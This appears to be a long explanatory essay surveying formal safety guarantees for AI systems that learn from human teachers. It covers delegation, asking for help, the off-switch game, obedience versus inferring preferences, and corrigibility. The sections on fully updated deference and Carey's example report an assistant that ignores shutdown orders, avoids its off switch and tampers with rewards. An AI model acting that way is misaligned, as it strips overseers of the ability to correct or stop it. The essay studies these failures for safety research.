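One of Kosoy's toy examples can be pictured as an old boiler with three unmarked buttons. One button heats the house for an hour and gives a reward of 1, one does nothing and gives 0, and one bursts the boiler, after which every hour gives 0. The owner knows which is which. The assistant has six hypotheses, one for each way of assigning the three effects to the three buttons.

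### How the learner decides when to ask

When the list of hypotheses is finite, the learner starts by giving each one the same probability. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after everything it observes, including the teacher's choices, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small cut-off. Before each step, it calculates the expected loss of every action, which is how much worse the action would be than the best one over the whole horizon, averaged over the remaining hypotheses. If some action has an expected loss below a threshold, the learner takes it. Otherwise it delegates to the teacher.

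At first, the assistant gives each button a one in three chance of bursting the boiler, so it delegates to the owner and counts the owner's presses. Once one button is clearly the most popular, the assistant stops delegating and presses that button every time. If the owner presses the useless button almost as often as the heating button, an assistant that always delegated would keep the boiler intact but heat the house only about half the time. The assistant can therefore do better than the owner by copying the owner's most common choice without the random mistakes.

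Kosoy also extends the theorem to countably infinite lists of hypotheses, but only in the limit of ever longer horizons. In that limit, any learner that maximises expected reward, given a starting probability for each hypothesis, also succeeds.

### How rational the teacher has to be

Kosoy scales the total reward over the horizon to lie between 0 and 1. With a horizon of t steps, wasting a step loses about 1/t, while entering a trap at the start can lose the full 1. She measures the teacher's β on the same scale. Roughly, the teacher must be less likely to take an action that loses ℓ than to take the best action, by a factor of exp(β × ℓ), so the best action must be the teacher's most likely one. The theorem also requires β to grow faster than t^(2/3).

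A reader of the essay explained where this exponent comes from. Suppose the learner acts whenever some action's expected loss is below

1 / (β × t^(1/x))

for some number x. Acting on at most t steps then loses at most t times this amount, or t^(1 − 1/x) / β.

Delegating also causes a loss of about 1/β each time, because the teacher is imperfect. When the learner delegates, its hypotheses differ on which action is best, and this difference shifts the odds of the teacher's choices by roughly β times the threshold t^(−1/x). The evidence from a single choice grows with the square of that shift, so the learner needs about t^(2/x) delegations to resolve the disagreement, for a total loss of t^(2/x) / β.

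Raising x reduces the number of delegations but lets the learner take worse actions on its own. The best compromise makes the two exponents equal:

1 − 1/x = 2/x, so x = 3

Both losses are then about t^(2/3) / β, and they vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3).

Ignoring constants, the learner delegates on the order of 10,000 times over a horizon of 1,000,000 steps, or 1% of the time, and about 100 times over a horizon of 1,000 steps, or 10%. At the longer horizon, an owner who is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1 per unit of unscaled reward has a β of 1,000,000 on Kosoy's scale, and the losses from acting and delegating are about 0.01 each. If β on that scale were only 10,000, each loss could be as large as 1, and the bound would rule nothing out.

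The dropped constants can matter. An owner with a β of exactly 10,000 would press the heating button only 1.01 times as often as the useless one, so telling the two apart reliably would take around 150,000 presses, not 10,000.

Another reader objected that a teacher who makes random mistakes must sometimes step into a trap, and that any fixed chance of doing so makes regret grow in proportion to time. Kosoy replied that the teacher's and the learner's policies both depend on the horizon. As the horizon grows, a trap loses more total reward, so a Boltzmann-rational teacher becomes less likely to step into it. The owner with β = 10,000 is e^(10,000) times less likely to burst the boiler than to heat the house.

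No real person is that careful. Someone who absent-mindedly presses the wrong button once in 10,000 times has a 63% chance of bursting the boiler during 10,000 delegations. Choosing a longer horizon does not make such slips rarer, so this may be the hardest part of the assumption to justify.

### Compromised teachers and mistaken ones

The theorem also allows for "corrupt" states, in which the teacher's choices no longer give any information about the teacher's values. This could happen if someone sabotages the connection between teacher and learner, manipulates the teacher, or takes the teacher's place, for example by stealing the owner's phone and answering the assistant's questions.

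Kosoy's proof covers corruption if two conditions hold. Some policy must be able to prevent corruption for a long time while keeping most of the reward. The uncorrupted teacher must also act as if the learner would switch to the worst possible policy as soon as corruption occurred. Corruption is then like any other trap, and the learner finds out from the teacher's choices which actions lead to it and avoids them.

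The second condition requires the owner to guard the phone as if losing it meant handing the house to an enemy. Kosoy considers this much too strong in general, because by the time a thief has the phone, the assistant may know the owner well enough to notice the change and continue without asking. A reader also found that the first condition is too loose about temporary harms. Being hit in the face with a brick on the second step counts as avoidable even if it always happens, because the loss does not last.

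The results so far assume that the teacher knows the environment. Kosoy admits that this is unrealistic and proves a corollary for a teacher who only has beliefs about it. If the learner correctly assumes that those beliefs are calibrated, so that things the teacher thinks 95% likely are true 95% of the time, it ends up doing as well as possible according to those beliefs.

For example, suppose the owner is 95% sure that the chimney is clear. Evenings by the fire are worth 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is blocked, because the first fire would then burn the house down. Evenings by the radiator are worth 0.8 either way. Under the owner's beliefs, the fire has an expected value of 0.95, so the assistant lights it. The corollary still holds if the chimney turns out to be blocked and the house burns down.

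Kosoy argues that one can hardly expect more, since no learner can guarantee low regret when a trap looks just like a good action. The corollary offers a way for the owner's knowledge to reach the assistant without anyone writing it down. The conclusion is stronger if the learner can safely find out which of the teacher's possible worlds is real, perhaps by testing the chimney with a smoke pellet. The learner then does nearly as well as possible in that world.

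### A teacher who only has to avoid traps

Few owners take the best action more often than any other in every situation. Kosoy weakened this requirement in a 2017 essay, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, and in the 2019 paper with the regret bound for N hypotheses. There the teacher only has to be sane, which means that they avoid traps and take a best long-run action with a probability above some small ε. An owner who presses the useless button 89% of the time and the heating button 11% of the time is sane, as long as they never burst the boiler.

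Kosoy's 2019 algorithm divides time into intervals. At the start of each interval, the learner draws a hypothesis at random, favoring likelier ones, and plans to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out, the teacher might take that action in that situation. If so, the learner treats the action as safe, because a sane teacher never steps into a trap. Otherwise, it delegates the decision to the teacher.

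The learner gains information whatever the teacher does. If the teacher takes the action, the hypothesis that ruled it out must be false. If the teacher keeps choosing something else, the hypothesis that favored the action becomes less likely, because it implied that the teacher would take it more than a fraction ε of the time. With ε = 0.1, the chance of the teacher avoiding such an action 50 times in a row is at most about 0.5%.

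The number of delegations grows only like the fourth root of the horizon. For 1,000,000 steps that is about 32, compared with 10,000 for the earlier theorem, but the 32 leaves out some large factors. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and ε = 0.1, the formula multiplies it by about 560, which gives roughly 18,000, and then by a constant whose value nobody has given.

The weaker assumption is enough only if the learner can observe the reward. An assistant that had to infer the reward from the owner with the 89% habit would conclude that the useless button was best. An assistant that could read a thermometer would try both of the buttons the owner presses and keep using the one that warms the house. This works for heating because a thermometer measures most of what the owner wants from a boiler. For a "nice" living room, someone would have to provide the reward signal by hand or write down the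 reward function, and either would be difficult.

The 2017 essay allows for corrupt states here too, in which the teacher and the reward signal stop being reliable. The teacher must never lead the learner into a corrupt state, and all the hypotheses must agree about the reward in every state that isn't corrupt. Kosoy says these requirements are still unrealistic for people. She adds that the theory cannot yet describe an AI system that people use to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes the teacher can already avoid every catastrophe without help.

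One can relax this slightly by allowing the teacher a chance of unsafe actions much smaller than ε. Kosoy has also suggested combining delegation with the idea behind quantilizers, so that a learner that stays statistically close to a mostly safe teacher inherits most of that safety.

### When the teacher cannot follow the plan

In a discussion of Kosoy's 2018 programme, Jessica Taylor, who devised the quantilizer, asked why anyone should expect such a teacher to exist. To avoid catastrophic actions, the teacher would need to understand much of what the AI system is doing. If the system is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and the teacher knows nothing about reactors, the teacher's next action may not be sane.

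At home, too, an owner who has never had an electrical accident may touch the wrong wire if the assistant rewires half the fuse box and then hands the job over. The owner's record of safe behaviour comes from situations they created and understood.

Kosoy agreed that this was a real problem. She wrote that a teacher may be sane when left alone, but a teacher who takes over midway cannot see the reasoning behind the learner's earlier steps. She proposed that the teacher keep a kind of diary that records, as far as possible, the reasons for each action. The diary counts as part of the environment, so a learner that restricts itself to things the teacher might do must keep the diary too. For example, a teacher would not start building a reactor without first reading an explanation of reactors, so the learner would have to write one before it started building.

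Taylor replied that this amounts to the same thing as transparency, meaning that people can see and understand the system's reasoning. Kosoy accepted the comparison but saw an advantage in getting transparency from the delegation scheme, without a separate technique. That would be a gain if it worked, but the owner would have to trust that the assistant's explanations were as honest as the owner's own notes, and an explanation can seem honest and still leave out the dangerous step. Kosoy wrote that the idea deserved a formal analysis, with the teacher modelled as a learner too.

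She listed other gaps herself. The teacher has to be ready to take over at any moment, which is impossible if the system acts many times a second. Treating a block of steps as a single action would give the teacher more time, but the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the length of the block. Ten steps with two options each make 1,024 combinations. The theorems also assume that an action has the same effects whoever performs it. In reality, handing a decision to the teacher can have effects of its own, since an owner who has answered forty questions about the boiler remembers them and may be annoyed.

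### Learning by teaching

Delegation helps little with goals that the teacher cannot reach. If Kosoy turns down a bet on a chess game against Kasparov, her refusal doesn't show whether she wants the money, and she would refuse again if handed the same decision. The theorem about hidden rewards excludes such cases by requiring the teacher's most likely action to already be the best one.

People can often recognise a good solution that they could not have found, and her proposed remedy relies on this. Her example is a puzzle about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The task is to match the points of two graphs so that the lines match as well. A machine that watches a person fail at this may not be able to tell what the person was trying to do. But it can work out a few plausible versions of the task, show the person an answer to each, and see which answer the person accepts.

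A seating plan for a family party has the same structure. The owner's attempt seats two feuding cousins side by side, either because the owner wants them to make up or ran out of chairs. The assistant can offer one plan that separates the cousins and another that keeps them together near the door, then see which the owner uses.

Kosoy calls the full scheme learning by teaching. It involves an operator, who acts, and an advisor, who gives the operator advice. The learner can choose to let these two people carry on without it, take the advisor's place and give advice, or take the operator's place and act. Nobody tells the learner what the advice means, so it has to work that out, probably from ordinary language.

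Advice can also do harm, since some of it might mislead the operator irreversibly. The learner is supposed to avoid this as it avoids other traps, by watching what advice the human advisor gives and how the operator responds. As of 2018, no theorem supported this proposal. A proof would have to assume that the operator follows advice because it serves the operator's values, not because it is persuasive. That assumption seems no easier to check than the ones about demonstrations.

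The scheme suggests which flaws a person can have while still holding definite values. The person may be unable to imagine some possible worlds and may act with a lot of random noise. They may also permanently lose their values or their ability to reason, provided that this rarely happens when they are left to themselves. Kosoy thought in 2018 that these flaws might come close to covering all human irrationality. The smoker who wants to quit is a hard case for that view, because smoking every day is neither random nor a failure of imagination.

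### Preparing for the worst plausible world

Kosoy's theorems require a teacher who takes the best action at least occasionally. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) assumes only that the teacher, called a mentor, follows one of the policies the learner considers possible. The learner sees its rewards, and it is cautious because it assumes the worst about the world.

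The learner gives each of its world models a probability. Starting with the most probable, it keeps models until their total probability exceeds a chosen share, such as 95%. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. Suppose an assistant has four models of the house, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. The first three add up to 98%, so it keeps those. Lighting the fire is worth 0.9 in the first two but 0 in the third, where the chimney is blocked. Using the radiator is worth 0.7 in the first two and 0.6 in the third. The worst-case values are 0 for the fire and 0.6 for the radiator, so the assistant uses the radiator. With a share of 85%, it would keep only the first two models and light the fire.

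Such a learner would never try anything new, so it needs a mentor. At each step, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.9, the worst-case value is 0.6 and the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the learner has a 15% chance of deferring. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0.

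Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner's prospects eventually become at least as good as the mentor's and that the chance of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove a safety theorem. For any event that is simple enough to describe, and any probability below 1, they can set the learner's pessimism so that, with at least that probability, the learner never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. This works even if nobody has told the learner which events are bad, or even thought of them.

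This helps when nobody in the household has foreseen a danger, such as drying towels over a candle. But the theorem applies to welcome events as well as harmful ones, so the assistant may also be too cautious to arrange the household's first surprise party. The theorem also doesn't protect against a second kitchen fire if the owner has already started one.

Cohen and Hutter also explain why they have the mentor act rather than watch for danger. A mentor might not recognise that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into that sequence alone. This partly answers Taylor's objection, since the owner does not have to understand the assistant's plans to veto them. However, the owner still has to cope with whatever situation the assistant hands over.

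The true world has to be on the learner's list. This assumption is mild, because the list can include every world that a computer program could simulate, but updating the probabilities of so many models is not feasible in practice. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that guarantees like the performance result compare the learner with how well the mentor would do from the learner's current situation. An assistant that has burnt the house down satisfies such a guarantee if it then does as well as the owner could in the ruins, so only the separate safety theorem guards against the fire.

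### Asking about unfamiliar situations

A learner can also decide when to ask for help without assigning probabilities to possible worlds. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a learner that asks a mentor when its situation is too different from those it has already asked about. The payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether minus the learner's. The learner sees only the mentor's answers, never the payoffs.

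The central assumption is "local generalization". It says that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|payoff of the mentor's action here − payoff here of the mentor's action there| ≤ L × distance between the two situations

Here L is a fixed number. The assumption is reasonable for boiler pressure, where an action that is safe at one reading is nearly as safe at a slightly higher one. It is less reasonable for a guest with a nut allergy, because two cakes can look alike even if only one is deadly. The distance can be based on any description of the situation, so including the ingredients would help, but someone has to know that they matter.

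This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps, there are always cases in which the learner almost certainly causes a catastrophe even though the mentor never would. They divide the range of situations into many small sections and choose the right action for each independently, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others. The learner therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but a risk of 1 in 1,000 at each of 10,000 steps leaves only about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

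To rule this out, the mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. For example, d is 1 for the class of policies where the owner opens a valve whenever the pressure is above some level. With this measure, the situations also must not cluster too tightly around a few points.

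The learner gives each candidate policy a weight and lowers it when the policy disagrees with one of the mentor's answers. At each step it picks a policy at random, favoring those with higher weights. It asks the mentor what to do at some randomly chosen steps, and also whenever the mentor has not yet chosen the policy's proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation.

Over T steps, if n numbers describe each situation, regret and the number of questions grow no faster than

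regret: T^(−1/(2n+1)) and questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

apart from constants and logarithms. For the boiler, n is 1. With 1,000,000 steps and a pressure scale from 0 to 1, the learner asks about 100,000 times and otherwise acts only within 0.0001 of a reading at which the owner took the same action. It makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds a risk of at most 0.0001 × L, for a total of about 0.01 × L.

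The bound gets worse quickly as situations become more complicated. If n is 10, the learner asks for help about 720,000 times in 1,000,000 steps, and the regret factor is still about 0.5. Reducing that factor to 0.01 would take 10^42 steps. The method also requires heavy computation. With d = 3 and a single number to describe each situation, the proof's list of candidate policies can have about 7 × 10^16 entries. Plaut and colleagues leave finding a faster algorithm as an open question.

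An owner wants more than to avoid catastrophe, and the 2024 paper ends with the question of whether a learner could also earn a high reward where mistakes are permanent. The 2025 paper shows that it can, under similar assumptions. It compares a learner and a mentor that start in the same situation and then act separately, so a learner that does permanent damage is no longer judged only on how well it copes afterwards. Plaut and colleagues show that average regret and the share of steps on which the learner asks the mentor for help both fall towards zero.

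The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe under every payoff function that meets the assumption also earns nearly as much as the mentor. Neither the engineer nor the learner needs to know the reward function, which makes the result attractive for values that nobody can write down. The result still assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Total regret grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, average regret per step after 1,000,000 steps is about 0.03 if n is 1 and about 0.53 if n is 10.

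Both papers measure regret against the mentor rather than the best possible policy, so an assistant with this guarantee may leave the dishes in the sink as often as its owner does. Kosoy's 2019 learner can approach the best policy with a teacher who is merely sane, but it must observe the reward, and the true hypothesis must be on a finite list. The formula for her bound contains the number of hypotheses but not the number of states, so Plaut and colleagues seem to be mistaken when they say that the bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

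All these methods need someone to ask. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing, which always earns 0, while acting can earn up to 1 or lose any amount. The learner abstains when a situation looks unfamiliar. If situations arrive independently from the same source, its average regret falls towards zero, although the bound again worsens exponentially with the number of features. If every situation lies far outside the familiar range, the learner cannot safely find out when acting is better than doing nothing, and Plaut proves that no algorithm can bring average regret down to zero. An assistant could use this method to leave a strange appliance alone, but not to control the heating during a frost, because doing nothing would let the pipes burst.

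## Guarantees that depend on the teacher's corrections

A learner that delegates needs an owner who can take over and act well, but judging a plan is often easier than carrying it out. An owner who can't rewire a fuse box may still know that they don't want the power off during dinner. Some guarantees therefore depend on the owner correcting the actions that the learner proposes.

### A game in which only the person knows the reward

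Much of this work uses the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a machine act in the same world, see each other's actions and receive the same reward at every step:

R(s, a_person, a_machine; θ)

Here, s is the situation, each a is an action, and θ stands for the numbers that fix the person's reward function. The person observes θ at the start. The machine starts with only a probability for each value of θ and has to learn more about θ from what the person does. Its goal is to maximise the person's reward, so an assistant whose owner wants coffee learns to make coffee for the owner, not to want coffee itself.

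The definition of the game assumes that the person knows θ, so no theorem about the game can support that assumption. The choice blindness experiments, in which people defended opinions they had just rejected, are a reason to doubt it.

Both players gain when the machine learns, so the person has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 staples, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person therefore does better to make one of each, which loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on what the robot makes.

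The game's solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected reward, averaged over the machine's starting probabilities for θ. It guarantees little for an owner whose tastes have a very low starting probability. The guarantee also depends on the owner following their half of the solution, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program a person to do that.

### Why an unsure machine accepts a veto

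Vetoing an action requires less of a person than teaching does. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a machine considering one action, worth U to the person. The machine can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. The person may be unable to write down their reward function, but in the game they know the action's value. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this value as "unknown to R but known to H", where R is the robot and H is the human.

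Acting is worth the average of U, and switching off is worth 0. A rational owner allows the action only if U is positive, so asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), which equals U when U is positive and 0 otherwise. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, asking is never worse than acting or switching off. Asking is strictly better than both if the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

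Suppose an assistant is considering giving away the books in the attic. There is a 0.6 probability that the owner wants the space, which makes the plan worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that the owner would miss the books, which makes it worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Asking first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, because a rational owner stops the plan whenever it would do harm.

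The veto helps only because it depends on U. If a power cut stopped half of all plans regardless of U, waiting to see whether the power failed would yield 1, which is less than acting would yield.

Owners also make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability p, asking yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 10 × p = 6 − 10p

This is more than 2 only when p is below 0.4. More generally, if the stakes are the same and the assistant thinks the plan is good with probability q, where q is at least 0.5, asking is better only when p is below 1 − q, the probability that the assistant's own best guess is wrong. An assistant that is 99% sure should ask only an owner who errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

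In this model, the owner's mistakes follow the Boltzmann rule, so they become rarer as more is at stake. With β = 0.1 and books worth ±10, the owner answers wrongly about 27% of the time, and asking yields 3.3, compared with 2 for acting without asking. If the books are worth only ±1, the owner errs about 48% of the time, and the assistant does better to decide alone. An owner who taps "yes" on every request provides no protection, because asking then yields the same 2 as acting.

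If the assistant's beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, asking beats the best alternative by

σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is the average rate at which the owner's chance of approving rises with U, and C is the chance that the owner overrules the assistant's best guess. A larger σ favours asking, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the assistant produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the assistant had more actions to choose from.

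*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a machine that estimates preferences from what a person communicates. The machine never disables its off switch if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it keeps the switch only if it is uncertain about their preferences. Uncertainty is not sufficient, since an assistant that is 60% sure about the books will still act alone if the owner is wrong 45% of the time.

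Even a perfect veto does not bound regret, because it only blocks harmful plans. An owner who approves a plan worth 1 may never hear about another worth 8.

### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the owner knows everything relevant that the assistant knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and show that the best arrangement may then have the assistant sometimes act without asking, even if the owner is perfectly rational.

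In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether its code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Old-style code gains 3 on version 1.0 and loses 1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New-style code gains 5 on version 2.0 and loses 5 on version 1.0, which it crashes. If the assistant always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, for an average of (5 − 1)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

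Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything useful that the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. They also prove that, in some cases, an assistant will ask less often if its owner knows more.

For example, suppose one guest is coming to dinner and the assistant has cooked either stew or curry. The owner can approve or cancel the meal but cannot find out which dish it is. All six combinations are equally likely, a cancelled dinner is worth 0, and the others have these values:

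| | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Curry | −5 | −5 | 8 |

If the owner knows only whether the guest is Ann, the assistant should always ask, and the owner should approve unless the guest is Ann. This averages about 1.17. If the owner knows exactly who is coming, always asking averages at most 1.5, because the owner has to cancel Ben's dinner in case it is curry. The assistant does better if it asks only about curry and serves stew without asking, which averages about 1.83. The better-informed owner is better off but has fewer chances to object, which is a problem for a guarantee that relies on the veto.

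Giving the assistant less information, or letting it and the owner exchange a limited number of messages, can also make it ask less often. If the assistant can communicate everything it has observed, the owner can safely decide. Communicating everything is easy when the message is "it's curry", but much harder when the plan depends on thousands of sensor readings.

Garber and colleagues also assume that asking has no downside in itself, and they cite a 2022 result by Freedman and Gleave that the original theorem needs this assumption. In the book example, asking was better than acting by 4, so if the interruption takes away more than 4, the owner would prefer the assistant to act.

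### Obeying or inferring

An owner's many orders over several months provide more information than a single veto. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare a machine that carries out every order with one that uses the orders to estimate θ and then takes the best action under that estimate. In their model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the better an action is, the more likely the owner is to order it.

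They prove that a machine that correctly averages over the possible values of θ never has a lower expected reward than an obedient one. The two always behave alike only if the person is perfectly rational. Any gain over obedience comes from orders the machine disobeys. People who make more mistakes gain more in the end, but the gain takes longer to arrive because their orders contain less information.

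The theorem requires a correct model of the person. With the owner who repeats grocery orders out of habit, an obedient assistant would lose less than one that inferred the reward from the Boltzmann model.

Milli and colleagues also simulated machines with the wrong list of features. A machine with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it should at first, but eventually gained the full advantage over an obedient machine. A machine with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than an obedient one. For example, if an assistant knows about price and taste but not that the owner likes to support a friend's shop, it will treat the owner's orders from that shop as mistakes and replace them.

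Such a machine may never carry out an order, no matter how often the person repeats it. Suppose three meals score −1, 0 and 1 on both price and taste, the only features in its model. No weighting of these features ranks the middle meal above both others, so the machine will not serve it, even if the person has a good reason to want it.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. A machine that chooses the θ under which the orders so far are most probable should follow almost any first order, because it can usually find weights that make that order best. The machine can therefore obey its first ten orders and check whether it would have followed each one if that order had been the first. If it would often have disobeyed, it is probably missing features and should continue to obey. In simulations, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them otherwise.

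### When the assistant has nothing left to learn

As the assistant becomes more certain about what its owner wants, it has less reason to ask. Once it has learned everything it can from its owner's behaviour, further corrections give it no new information, so it has no reason to accept them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as an objection from MIRI to the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

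Ignoring a mistaken veto does the owner no harm if the assistant has learned the right reward function, but an assistant that is certain of the wrong one is dangerous. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A plan is worth 2 to half of all owners and −50 to the other half, while a safe alternative is worth 1 to everyone. In 10% of assistants, a sign error by the programmer turns the −50 into +54. A faulty assistant may correctly identify which kind of owner it has and still choose the plan. If the owner orders it to shut down, it treats the order as a rare random mistake, because it calculates that shutting down is never best.

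In 5% of cases, a faulty assistant's owner would lose 50. This lowers the average reward by 2.5, while the other cases can raise it by less than 2, so the average is negative whatever the owner does. The off-switch theorem does not apply, because it assumes the machine's beliefs about the owner's reward are correct.

Carey then tries several repairs. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the owner can ask for the safe alternative and shut down any assistant that ignores the request, which yields an average of 0.9. But a faulty assistant will avoid situations where the owner can give the order, if it is able to. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working assistant shut down. Rewarding shutdown with exactly what the assistant would have expected from continuing works if avoiding the switch leaves it slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding the switch leaves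 it even slightly better off, for example because it can use the switch's parts for something else.

Carey also finds a gap in the ten-order test. An assistant that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one will record both under the same name, predict its owner's orders perfectly and then always take the bad action. Carey's preferred remedy is a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The rest of the system must also have no incentive to remove the module. He thinks such a design is feasible but does not provide one.

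Defenders of assistance games reply that permanent deference is impossible, because a rational learner cannot keep treating its owner as better informed once it has learned everything the owner can teach it. They think engineers should make sure that the learner reaches the right answer. Critics doubt that anyone can do this reliably, and they want corrections to work as protection when the learner is wrong. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the goal as a machine that allows for its whole formula for learning from people being wrong, without treating that possibility as just one more uncertainty to average over, which is hard to formalise.

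Partial identifiability partly supports the defenders. If a learner keeps every reward function consistent with the data, and its owner has never let the bath overflow, it remains unsure how bad a flood would be and so still has a reason to ask before risking one. But a learner with the wrong behavioural model can still become sure of a false reward function, so the objection is strongest where nobody can confirm that the model is correct.

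*Human Control* (2023) gives a guarantee that a machine in an assistance game never keeps running when a vigilant person would have asked it to stop, but the guarantee assumes four conditions. The machine must be able to work out the hidden factor behind the person's choices, must know what the person has observed and must control its own shutdown. The person must never request an unnecessary shutdown.

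In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues set out five criteria for accepting correction, which include shutting down on request and not interfering with the shutdown button. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no machine that maximises a single reward function can meet all five across a broad class of environments. In these environments the machine can, among other things, tamper with its reward and receive more than twice the previous maximum at every later step. The theorem does not rule out designs that do not depend on a single reward function, such as Carey's separate module.

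### Owners who are still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the person knows the reward. Someone new to a town, for example, cannot reliably veto a restaurant they have never tried. In each round, the person suggests one of several options, and the robot chooses that option or another. The person experiences the result, but the robot sees only the suggestions and its own choices.

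An owner who already knows what they like is easy to help. Suppose they suggest the better of two restaurants 73% of the time, independently each evening, and dinner there is worth 1 unit more than dinner at the other. An assistant that always books the restaurant they have suggested most often loses at most about 9 units in total, however long it serves them. If they suggest the better one only 51% of the time, the limit is about 5,000 units.

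The same assistant can fail with an owner who is still learning. Suppose pizza is always worth 0.6, while a new Thai restaurant is worth 1 on 80% of evenings and 0 on the rest. If the first Thai meal is bad, an owner who goes by past averages will suggest pizza the next evening. Soon the assistant orders only pizza, so the owner learns nothing more about Thai food and loses an average of 0.2 an evening forever.

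A better assistant orders every option at scheduled times and otherwise follows the owner's most common suggestion. The scheduled orders become less frequent but never stop, so the owner's average for each option approaches its true value. Chan and colleagues prove that average regret falls to zero if the owner suggests the option with the best average so far more often than any other option. The owner doesn't need to know in advance what they like, but they must recognise a good meal after eating it, and their tastes must stay the same.

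People who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. An owner might follow the rule "win-stay, lose-shift", returning to a restaurant after a good meal and switching after a bad one. If one of two restaurants is good 80% of the time and the other 50%, then choosing alone, this owner will spend about 29% of evenings at the worse one in the long run. But an assistant can infer from each of the owner's suggestions whether the last meal was good, so it can choose as well as if it had experienced every meal itself. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the best possible learner.

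They also show that the suggestions must carry enough information. With N options, an assistant that picks a wrong one with probability at most f needs at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1

bits of information from them about which option is best. For eight restaurants and an error rate of 10%, that is 1.7 bits. The bound applies to any algorithm, so if an owner's suggestions reveal too little, better software cannot make up for it. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, these results concern helping the person and do not involve learning the reward function itself.

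Chan and colleagues tested trained assistants on simulated people who had 50 rounds to choose among four options. With help, the person who followed a win-stay, lose-shift strategy had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unaided strategy. That regret doubled when the assistant wrongly assumed this person already knew their preferences. Most of the simulated people did worse with help based on that assumption than with no help.

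One assistant was trained for people who usually choose the option with the best average result so far. It helped every type of person except one who already learned nearly optimally. Another assistant, trained for that near-optimal learner, made results worse for five of the six types. An engineer who doesn't know how an owner learns might therefore do better to assume a simple learner than an ideal one. But no real people took part, and the options stayed the same throughout, whereas a real owner's choices can change which options are available later.

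## Guarantees for language models trained on human comparisons

An assistant receives suggestions and corrections one at a time, and only from its owner. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect simpler evidence in bulk by showing people two replies to the same request and asking which is better. Nobody has to write down a reward function, demonstrate a good reply or say how much better one reply is.

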